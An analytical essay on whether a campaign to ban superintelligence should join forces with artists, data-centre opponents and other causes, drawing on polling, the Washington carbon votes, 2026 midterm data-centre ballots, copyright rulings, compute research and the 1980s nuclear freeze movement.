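Polls since 2023 have found that roughly two-thirds of Americans favour stopping superintelligence. In September 2023, 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. In February 2026, the institute asked 1,004 likely voters about the prohibition in the Declaration's wording, and 69 percent agreed, 9 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. The apparent rise may not be real, because the wording changed between polls. The institute campaigns for a ban, but Data for Progress found similar support, 68 percent, for the Sanders and Casar bill.

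Support for a ban looks much weaker when voters can choose something milder. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that, in forced choices in June 2026, likely voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but compulsory safety standards to an outright ban by 66 to 21 percent. The institute concludes in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that most voters want measures for safe deployment rather than either extreme.

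The ban in that poll covered more powerful AI systems in general, so a respondent who wanted safety standards for next year's chatbots and a prohibition on superintelligence had no way to say so. Even so, the poll suggests that a bill requiring safety standards could draw more supporters away from a ban than any argument about AI art would.

Polls about a pause give results in between. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Politico poll in September in which 48 percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing. In the CBS News poll that month, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which helps to explain why they wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

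Not everyone who backs a ban fears extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 33 percent saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. If 69 percent want superintelligence prohibited, at least half of them either have another reason or think a lower risk of extinction is enough. The 69 percent figure comes from a different poll with a different sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the public already supports the ban for many reasons, whether or not a campaign mentions them.

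### AI art and the missing overlap

Polls on AI art are patchier, and many of them are about consent. In a US survey on AI-made music reported by Malay Mail (2025), about 62 percent said AI creators should seek permission, and roughly a third were open to songs by AI versions of well-known artists. Some people presumably held both views. Digital Camera World's *I'm an AI-exhausted photographer* cites a YouGov survey in which 42 percent of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI altogether. That view is more hostile than wanting consent, and it covers chatbots as well as pictures.

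Nobody seems to have published a poll that shows how many supporters of a superintelligence ban also want limits on AI art, so the real value of the most important number in the invented example is unknown. If the figures of 69 percent for the ban and 62 percent for permission are accurate, between 31 and 62 percent of voters support both. A package could therefore lose anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the ban's supporters.

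The overlap is probably towards the higher end. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. If worries about art and superintelligence are linked in the same way, a campaign combining the two would lose fewer people than if the worries were independent, but there would also be fewer people worried about art left for a ban campaign to recruit. A pollster could measure the overlap cheaply by asking the same 1,000 people both questions.

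Party allegiance also matters, but adding AI art would do little to tilt a campaign towards either party. Only 22 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats were comfortable with music that AI had made without any human contribution, according to Malay Mail. Adding the environment is riskier, because about two-thirds of Democrats but only 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on it in an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams reported. Limits on new data centres, however, had about 60 percent support regardless of party. Campaigners who wanted to add an environmental issue might therefore lose fewer Republicans by talking about data centres and electricity prices than about the climate.

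### When people accept a list they partly dislike

Real voters often accept a package even if they dislike part of it, unlike the voters in the invented example. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 80 percent preferred an approach that combined human control with child protection, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, while 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Presumably some of the 80 percent didn't agree with every part of that approach but still preferred it to the alternative.

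*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared climate plans whose contents varied at random. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each policy raised or lowered support for a plan. Plans became more popular when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

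This is the best evidence that a package can gain supporters, because it includes trade-offs that the invented example leaves out. Someone who mildly dislikes a carbon policy may accept it to get higher wages, and some of the invented voters who want limits on AI art but not a ban on superintelligence might accept both. In the independent case, the package could in principle reach 80 percent, but only if everyone cared more about the part they liked than the part they disliked.

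Limits on AI art would probably not work this way. Climate policy can raise bills or put people out of work, and a minimum wage or job guarantee helps make up for that, but people who use image generators would see limits on AI art as a second loss on top of a superintelligence ban. Help for workers who lose income to AI is much closer to the climate packages, although nobody has yet tested it alongside such a ban.

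The experiment also measured average support, which a package can raise while losing the people a campaign most needs. A climate plan that gained many Democrats and lost a few Republicans would have more support in a survey but might still fail in the Senate. Unlike voters in Washington State, respondents judged the plans without seeing months of hostile advertising.

### Two carbon votes in Washington State

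Washington State voted on a narrow carbon tax in 2016 and on a broader carbon fee two years later. The 2016 measure, Initiative 732, would have taxed fossil fuels at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide from 2017 and $25 from 2018, rising gradually after that. It would have returned the money by cutting the state sales tax by one percentage point, nearly abolishing a business tax on manufacturers and giving low-income working households rebates of up to $1,500 a year. The idea was that conservatives could accept a carbon tax that did not make government bigger.

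Carbon Washington, a group founded by the economist Yoram Bauman, proposed I-732, and a few Republican state senators endorsed it. Business groups opposed it, but so did many people who wanted strong climate policy. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of unions, environmental organisations and groups representing communities of colour, wanted the carbon tax revenue to pay for clean energy and help the communities that pollution hurt most. The state Democratic Party opposed the measure, and the Sierra Club declined to support it. Some critics worried about the state budget, because official forecasters expected the tax cuts to cost nearly $800 million more than the carbon tax would raise over six years. The measure lost with 40.75 percent of the vote.

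Many of the groups that had refused to support I-732 wrote their own measure, Initiative 1631 (I-1631). It would have charged $15 per ton from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation. It would have spent 70 percent of the money on clean air and energy, 25 percent on water and forests, and 5 percent on preparing communities for climate change. Part of the spending had to benefit the places most affected by pollution, and tribal nations would have had a say in projects on their land. Unions, tribes, environmental groups and Bill Gates backed it. The campaign against it, funded mostly by oil companies, raised about $31 million, roughly twice as much as its supporters did. I-1631 also lost, with 43.44 percent of the vote.

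The coalition's version did 2.7 points better. The coalition may have helped, but 2018 was a midterm election in a good year for Democrats, while 2016 was a presidential election. The two measures also differed in price, in how they would have used the money and in how much their opponents spent. Two votes are too few to separate these effects. Both measures lost, so neither a broad coalition nor a narrow, conservative-friendly design was enough to win.

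Using precinct results, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019) found in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* that conservatives preferred the 2016 measure and liberals preferred the broader 2018 one. Broadening the measure therefore gained supporters on the left and lost them on the right. That may have been a reasonable trade in Washington State, where Democrats usually win statewide, but it would be a worse one for a treaty that needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

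Potential allies may oppose a separate superintelligence ban if it ignores them, as the 2016 campaign for I-732 also showed with a narrow measure. But the potential allies who opposed I-732 objected mainly to how it spent the large revenue it raised, which went to tax cuts they would not have chosen. A superintelligence ban raises no money, so artists and unions have less to object to. They can also endorse it and publish a list of what it leaves out, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did with the Declaration.

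Washington's legislature eventually passed a carbon price in 2021, in a law that makes large polluters buy permits and spends the proceeds on climate projects. In 2024, 62 percent of voters voted against repealing it. By then people could see what the money paid for, and opponents were the ones asking for a change. A spending package may be more useful for defending an existing law than for winning a first vote.

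Anderson and colleagues estimated that the Washington campaigns reduced support for carbon pricing by about 20 percentage points from the level that surveys had suggested. This is their most worrying result for any ban campaign, though it does not concern packages. Support for the Sanders and Casar bill would fall from 68 percent to 48 if a well-funded opposition had the same effect.

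## Whether copyright and data-centre victories would slow superintelligence

An alliance can help a campaign even if it brings in no new supporters. If a copyright law or a cancelled data centre slowed the companies racing to build superintelligence, campaigners for a superintelligence ban would benefit, whether or not the artists and residents who secured it cared about extinction. How much the campaigners benefited would depend on how the companies responded.

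### Barnett's argument about "neo-luddites"

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI images on ArtStation, a website where they display their work. A few people were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules. Matthew Barnett wrote *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022) in reply to friends who thought that people worried about extinction should side with the artists, since anything that hampered AI would gain time. Barnett called people who resist AI to protect their livelihoods "neo-luddites", after the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

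Barnett didn't mind if campaigners told artists that they also wanted to delay AI, for a different reason. He objected to campaigners promoting the artists' policies because they thought those policies were better than nothing. Developers need three main inputs: computing power (compute), data and better algorithms. If a law restricts one of them, work on the others continues, so the law affects what kind of AI people build as well as how soon they build it. A shortage of data would lead to different systems from a shortage of compute. Some systems are easier than others to align, which means giving them the aims their developers intend, and a law written to protect illustrators would favour those systems only by coincidence.

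Barnett also thought a poor law could be hard to get rid of. If it were removed, AI might improve suddenly, because developers would have kept working on everything the law didn't restrict. The law might also hinder alignment research. He imagined Congress allowing commercial models to train only on very permissively licensed material, such as books old enough to be out of copyright. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to a person from more than 95 years ago, and researchers might not be able to get modern text to teach it human values.

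Readers questioned most of this in the comments. One who accepted the "neo-luddite" label said they had never heard visual artists ask for a complete ban on copyrighted training data. This reader said artists wanted consent and payment, which musicians were already more likely to get, and so considered the model from 95 years ago a stretch. Other readers argued that any rule that makes AI harder or less profitable to develop will slow it down. They said restrictions on image generators would cut the revenue of companies that also do riskier research, and might set legal precedents for other kinds of AI.

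Several readers thought the supposed harm to alignment research was speculative. One expected the useful data to be ratings and direct feedback on a model's answers, which artists' copyrights don't cover. Another pointed out that a restriction that hampered alignment research could still be worthwhile if it hampered dangerous research more.

Some readers supported Barnett. One argued that language models pick up human values largely by imitating what people write, so a narrower range of writers might give them a narrower range of values. Another feared that copyright limits would hold back responsible projects in Western countries while less responsible ones elsewhere continued.

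The most technical comment suggests that the level of a restriction matters as much as its existence. Suppose a developer using today's algorithms needs 1,000 units of compute and data to reach transformative AI by brute force, and the result would probably be unsafe. With much better algorithms, an unsafe system would take 10 units and a safe one 100. (The numbers are invented, and the commenter was unsure of the order.) A limit of 500 would block the brute-force route but allow the safe design. A limit of 5 would block everything and delay transformative AI. But if governments then raised the limit gradually, it would pass through the range from 10 to 100, where a developer could build the unsafe system but not the safe one. Nobody has drafted a copyright law with such a level in mind, which supports Barnett's complaint that these laws are badly aimed.

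His critics were more persuasive about politics. One wrote that people worried about extinction can't choose which regulations governments adopt, and that with luck they will join negotiations in which everyone else wants something different. Barnett made an exception for short timelines. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, he wrote, helping vaguely friendly groups to pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". Those five years end in December 2027, and many employees of the leading companies now expect AI to take over AI research at about that time. But he also predicted that as AI advanced, it would become easier to get people to regulate it explicitly because of the risk of extinction. The Sanders and Casar bill suggests he was right, and supporting it would be a better use of campaigners' time than working on copyright law.

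### Training rulings and the Anthropic settlement

American judges have made Barnett's public-domain scenario look unlikely. In June 2025, in a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books the company had bought and scanned was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against another group of authors, mainly because they had offered too little evidence that its models damaged the market for their books. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful if authors could prove such damage. Another developer, Ross Intelligence, had lost to Thomson Reuters that February, but it had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool that didn't generate text.

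Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement gave it no licence for future training, but it may not need one if other courts follow Alsup, because it can buy and scan a copy of each book.

The sum was a record for an American copyright case, but AI companies' budgets have grown quickly since. Sacra, which researches technology companies, takes its figure for Anthropic's revenue from the company's stock-market filing. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*, a news digest from early 2026, reported that four cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year.

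| Amount to compare | Size | $1.5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 9% |
| Four cloud companies' planned spending in 2026 | $650 billion | 0.2% |

The settlement cost Anthropic a third of a year's revenue when it signed, but a year later the company took in that amount in about eight days. Paying authors evidently didn't stop it growing, since its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same months in 2025. Even if ten developers each paid as much as the settlement every year, the total of $15 billion would be a little over 2 percent of the cloud companies' planned spending.

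At these rates, the leading companies can pay for licences without slowing down much, but most universities and start-ups couldn't afford $3,000 a book for half a million books. A right to refuse would slow developers more than a right to payment, because no budget can overcome a refusal. Some artists want that right, but many of the largest rights-holders want to sell licences, and a developer could probably build a very capable model using only material from willing rights-holders.

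Copyright also has least to do with the abilities that ban campaigners fear most. A system that could take over AI research would need to be good at programming and mathematics, which it wouldn't learn from illustrations or pop songs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that models learn to write code and solve science problems partly through reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that comes after they have learned to predict text. Many programming and mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check, and developers can produce more of these problems without copying copyrighted books.

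### The November 2026 ballots

Campaigns against data centres target compute, which matters more to the most advanced systems than any particular set of books. They also win more often. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided several dozen local measures on data centres. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* counted 45 completed votes, 44 of which backed new restrictions or rejected a development. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported 40 such results out of 41. The trackers seem to define data-centre measures differently.

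Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. Many of the other measures were milder. The National Law Review found that the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest, was to cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Other measures stopped construction temporarily, for example for 180 days, or required officials to get voters' approval first. A 25-megawatt cap excludes the biggest AI sites, which can draw a gigawatt, or 40 times as much. But state law often protects projects that already have permits, and owners of existing data centres may profit, since they can charge higher rents when local limits keep out competitors.

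The Center for AI Safety doubts that such votes can do much about catastrophic risk. Companies turned away by one state will build in another, and under a nationwide ban they would have an enormous incentive to build abroad. The record so far fits this view. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were rushing to secure small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the new caps.

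There is less evidence about moves abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as part of the trend, but Google might have expanded there anyway. If American votes do push data centres overseas, an American law against superintelligence would cover fewer of the relevant computers.

Statewide rules could do more than town votes. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year halt to new data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas in November, has called for a moratorium in the state, a hub of AI construction. After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoria that could affect about 45 percent of planned American expansion, according to International Business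 Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. The moratoria may delay that expansion by only a few months, but they would affect a far larger share than the 300 local bans did. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, came out for a nationwide moratorium the day after the vote, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

### Progress without new buildings

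Even a nationwide data-centre moratorium would leave companies free to improve their algorithms. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that a few took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Outsiders had generally guessed higher. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs barely grow.

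Other estimates support this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the model that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimated that the requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. If Epoch's rate continued, then in about two and a half years developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now while staying under the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. At a rate of 60, it would take less than 14 months. This is why the treaty also restricts research into better training methods, which no data-centre ballot does.

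However, these rates come from years when compute was also growing very fast, and researchers need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. A company could use a great deal of compute on experiments and then a modest amount on its final training run, so McCandlish's figures don't show that compute has stopped mattering. He and Kaplan both say it still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

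*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which a freeze on compute would slow research considerably but not stop it. In the model, software progress is proportional to research labour (including work done by AI) to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI multiplied a company's research labour by ten, progress would be ten times as fast if compute also grew tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast if compute stayed the same. Halving compute without changing labour would slow progress by a little over a quarter.

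Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli thinks the company would have increased its research compute to keep up with its faster researchers, and that counting this brings AI's share below half. AI's share is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

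Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute an even larger role in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the length of tasks AI can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, as has compute. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so if compute grew half as fast, task length would too. But the model rules out by assumption one of the outcomes ban campaigners most fear, a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware.

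Some algorithmic improvements also yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers: one technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that couldn't expand would miss some of those gains, but Davidson guesses that this would do little to prevent a software intelligence explosion.

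A limit on research compute could therefore slow superintelligence, and Tadepalli's argument supports such limits. Blocking new data centres is an indirect way to impose one. Anthropic and OpenAI already have many chips, which they divide between serving customers and doing research. If they ran short, they could raise prices or limit chatbot use without cutting research, so a moratorium might affect their customers well before their researchers.

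### Local fights as a source of political power

Some advocates value local victories over data centres less for the megawatts they block than for their effect on politicians. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report. Ynet attributes the AI safety side's success to the way it turned an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, children's safety and above all data centres. Before the vote, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that a few prominent results could convince "everybody else in the political business" that the revolt against AI was real. One of those results was a victory for Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who went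 on to win after centring his campaign on opposition to data centres.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Wiblin thinks the backlash has made major action on AI more likely. He expects that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers much harder. His first suggestions for Congress are much less demanding than a ban. They are measures that both parties already like, such as better protection against the theft of AI models.

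It is also unclear how much the voters were thinking about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, points to a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th out of 11 issues, and to an October survey in which less than 1 percent of voters put them first. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Voters who are angry about their electricity bills may have no opinion on superintelligence.

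The Senate race in Michigan shows how anger over local data centres can leave open the question of whether to pause AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, who favours stronger measures such as a pause, beat Mike Rogers, who had backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. A voter who cared only about data centres could have been content with either candidate. The Center for AI Safety says support for a pause among the new members comes mostly from progressives like El-Sayed, and it doesn't know whether others will join them.

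Data centres can also divide the people a broad campaign is meant to unite. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* calls them a "slippery target", because their effects are local and unions defend them. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought a proposed national moratorium was crude and likely to backfire.

### Allies who get what they want

Companies can settle many of these grievances without slowing down. In March, AI firms signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising that data centres won't raise household electricity bills. According to Tom's Hardware, President Trump has also made data centres pay an energy dividend to nearby communities. Neither measure prevented the industry's losses at the ballot box, but the National Law Review still advises developers to talk to residents early about power, water, jobs and taxes. A company that builds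 its own power plant and pays for a new school may win over people who voted against it in November.

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people with a large data centre under construction, was the only town where a proposed restriction failed. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure that would have slowed such projects. The mayor defended the data centre as a source of tax revenue. A councillor, Chris Higgins, warned that the developer might try to take its site out of the city, and said that if the project was going ahead, "we want to make sure the city benefits". Once a town relies on tax revenue from a data centre, its leaders have a reason to oppose a ban that might leave it unused.

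Residents who stop a data centre may then lose interest in AI, and the company may install the same computers in a nearby county. The nuclear disarmament movement faced a similar problem when the 1963 test ban moved nuclear testing underground.

Licensing could satisfy rights-holders and also give them a stake in the industry's growth. A record company that earned a share of an AI firm's revenue would lose money if the firm had to stop improving its product. An illustrator who received one payment for past copying would lose less, and might go on objecting to AI pictures for years. So the members of the artists' coalition with the most money and the best lobbyists may be the most likely to leave it.

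Such allies can still be useful. Some groups, like Food & Water Watch, widen their aims over time, and residents have a reason to stay organised when a moratorium lasts only 180 days. But a campaigner who hopes data-centre opponents will eventually support a ban on superintelligence would do better to ask them during the dispute than after the company has paid or left.

### What a ban would leave for artists

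A superintelligence ban, like a pause, would not by itself take today's text and image generators off the market. The ceiling on training runs in MIRI's treaty would also permit new image generators. The original Stable Diffusion, one of the programs artists protested against in 2022, took about 150,000 hours to train on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to its documentation. If the chips had run at their full rated speed throughout, that would have been about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, a sixth of the treaty's ceiling. Under the treaty, a company could train it again from scratch on the same pictures if it accepted monitoring.

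A ban wouldn't compensate anyone for past copying or make platforms label AI-made work. It might also weaken artists' bargaining position, because developers have most reason to pay for new material when they are about to train a new model, and a ban would mean fewer large models. Residents near data centres might gain more, since companies would have less use for the very largest sites. But the treaty would move powerful chips into monitored facilities, which would need land, water and electricity.

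## How campaigns against nuclear weapons chose their demands

Campaigners against nuclear weapons also feared for human survival, and many of their likely allies cared more about other issues. Two American campaigns responded to this in opposite ways. Mobilization for Survival, which began in 1977, combined disarmament with several other causes, while the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which grew out of a 1980 proposal, asked only for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

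### Four goals and one demand

Mobilization for Survival wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, ban nuclear power, stop the arms race and fund human needs. Seven of its members explained in *Survival* (Garrison, 1977) that the goals were broad on purpose. They had seen the movement against the Vietnam War drift apart once the war ended in 1975, and not even the American role in overthrowing Chile's elected government could revive it. They concluded that a movement with one narrow aim can collapse when it achieves that aim or the aim stops mattering.

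They also thought the four goals belonged together, because reactors can supply material for bombs and money that goes to missiles can't go to housing or schools. People who accepted both arguments could easily support the whole list. An engineer who dreaded nuclear war but wanted more reactors would have had to overlook part of it. That may have been possible in practice. A rival left-wing group noted in its 1977 minutes (held by the Marxists Internet Archive) that organisations seemed able to affiliate if they agreed with "all or most" of the programme. Many organisations did affiliate, but the core stayed on the left. The Harvard Crimson's *'Sixties Holdovers'* (1983) suggested that active members would not object to that description.

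In mid-1979 Randall Forsberg, the defence researcher who proposed the Freeze, urged peace groups to unite behind two goals: a halt to the nuclear arms race and an end to military intervention abroad. By December, when she spoke at Mobilization for Survival's annual meeting, she had dropped the second goal, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She also changed the first. Mobilization and its main backers already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, but Forsberg told them that "the great majority of the American people" would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop.

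She favored even-handed proposals before the campaign began. While working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, she learned that test-ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets on three. According to a history of the 1980s published by Macmillan, she wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which four peace organisations published in April 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft that would carry them. It left reductions for later and described this freeze as a verifiable first step. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", Forsberg said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

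Randy Kehler, a community organiser in western Massachusetts, wanted a way to discuss the arms race with his neighbours. The Senate was then debating SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty that set detailed limits on long-range missiles and bombers but would achieve so little that peace activists hardly knew whether to support it. A freeze was easier to discuss. Kehler, who later became the freeze campaign's first national coordinator, recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, a 1987 interview, that he could ask neighbours what they thought of both countries stopping the arms race and then negotiating cuts. Even those who loathed the Soviet Union found it hard to object.

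The organisers tried to look ordinary, so they turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St Louis. Most of the leaders were pacifists or longstanding critics of military spending, and Kehler had been to prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft. But they didn't ask people to agree with their views on American foreign policy before signing a petition.

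### The ballots of 1980 and 1982

Kehler and other activists put a freeze on the November 1980 ballot in 62 western Massachusetts towns, and it won in 59. Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up, won the presidency the same day. The historian Henry Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 33 of the communities that voted on the freeze chose Reagan, and 30 of those also backed the freeze. Kehler thought voters saw Reagan as a strong new leader and the freeze as common sense, and didn't connect the two choices.

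In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported a nuclear freeze. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent supported a freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

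People who disagreed about much else also supported the freeze. The AFL-CIO and 25 national unions endorsed it, although organised labour had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. Among evangelical Christians, the preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned hard against it while Billy Graham spoke in favour, and Maar cites a Gallup poll in which evangelicals supported it by more than three to one. Falwell's followers could vote for a freeze without changing their minds about abortion or school prayer. They would have had to accept much more to support Mobilization's full list of demands, as would unions whose members built reactors.

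The single demand was only part of the reason for the Freeze's success. Mobilization for Survival started under Jimmy Carter, while the Freeze grew under Ronald Reagan, whose officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Kehler remembered somebody joking that the campaign doubled in size every time Reagan opened his mouth. The huge European peace demonstrations of autumn 1981 also helped. A campaign with four goals would surely have grown in those years too, though perhaps not among Reagan's own voters.

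Local groups could still add demands. In Memphis, Freeze activists worked with public housing tenants, and their petition asked the government to move money from new nuclear weapons to social programmes. Some people feared that this would put off supporters of disarmament who favoured welfare cuts. Southern Exposure (1982) reported that nobody had yet objected while signing, but two workers at a Memphis peace centre that wanted the issues joined wrote the article. The article also pointed to a weakness in demanding only a freeze. By one estimate, a freeze in 1983 could have put more than 300,000 jobs at risk, and very few Freeze groups had plans for the workers. In Oak Ridge, Tennessee, campaigners had not yet convinced employees at the local weapons plant that there would be other work for them.

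### Who would lead the march of 12 June 1982

The movement's largest rally had broader demands than the Freeze campaign. Between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. According to Pacifica Radio Archives, the rally's official title called for a freeze, reductions in nuclear arms and a "Transfer of Funds from the Military to Human Needs".

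The organisers had argued for months over how much further to go. HuffPost's *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*, by the historian Vincent Intondi, describes a separate alliance, the Third World and Progressive People's Coalition, led largely by the National Black United Front. It wanted unilateral nuclear disarmament, an end to American military aggression in Central America and an end to racism in the United States. Unilateral disarmament contradicted the Freeze, because Forsberg's appeal depended on both countries stopping together. The demand about Central America brought back the subject she had dropped in 1979.

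David McReynolds of the War Resisters League, a pacifist group, objected that the rally was not about civil rights or the treatment of poor Americans. John Collins, whose organisation Clergy and Laity Concerned helped to found the rally committee, blamed much of the trouble on the peace movement itself. He said its members were mostly white and middle-class, and many didn't know how to work with groups that weren't. A statement in the archive of the UCLA Asian American Studies Center suggests that by 19 April, less than eight weeks before the march, there was a committee to negotiate the dispute.

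Intondi says that half the rally's leaders were Black by the time it took place. In a later talk, summarised by Maya Deutchman for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he said that the quarrel had nearly stopped the rally and that the people who wanted to link the issues won. They seem to have gained more in the leadership than in the demands. Sinclair (2023), in *Vincent J Intondi, Saving the World from Nuclear War*, lists minority leadership and the condemnation of superpower intervention as separate sticking points. The rally's title mentioned human needs, but neither racism nor intervention. Forty years later, in The Nation's *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters*, one of the organisers still felt that the coalition had not always made the best decisions.

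Any campaign with a single demand benefits from separating disputes over who helps run it from disputes over what it demands. A committee that gives half its seats to Black organisers lets them help decide what the campaign asks for, a say that critics of separation have found missing, without asking marchers to endorse anything new. Adding a sentence about Central America to the official slogans, however, might have lost the support of people who backed Reagan's policy there.

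Some organisers thought it was a mistake to treat nuclear weapons as a separate issue. Cora Weiss, who ran the disarmament programme at Riverside Church and probably convened the first planning meeting, said in October that year that "survival is not a single issue" and that people needed jobs as well as peace. Leslie Cagan, the main organiser, told Intondi for the Arms Control Association that the rally's greatest success was to bring in groups that had never worked on nuclear weapons, many of which carried on for years. The crowd was less united about what should happen next. Time's *Flush with success, antinuclear groups still lack direction* found an overwhelming majority for an immediate freeze, alongside factions promoting causes ranging from day care to African development.

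The broad programme at the Central Park rally didn't prevent the movement from using a narrow one in later votes, including Wisconsin's. Five months after the rally, most of the people who voted on the freeze saw a single ballot question that didn't mention military budgets or social spending.

### What the Freeze won

The freeze campaign never won a freeze. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed one in May 1983 by nearly two to one. Later that month, it voted for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. Kehler recalled that most of the members who had backed the freeze also voted for the missile. The resolution was not binding, so they risked little by supporting it. He guessed that fewer than a hundred of them, and perhaps only 50, had ever thought the freeze was a good idea. The Senate rejected the freeze, and Reagan was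 re-elected in 1984 even though the Democratic Party had put the freeze in its platform.

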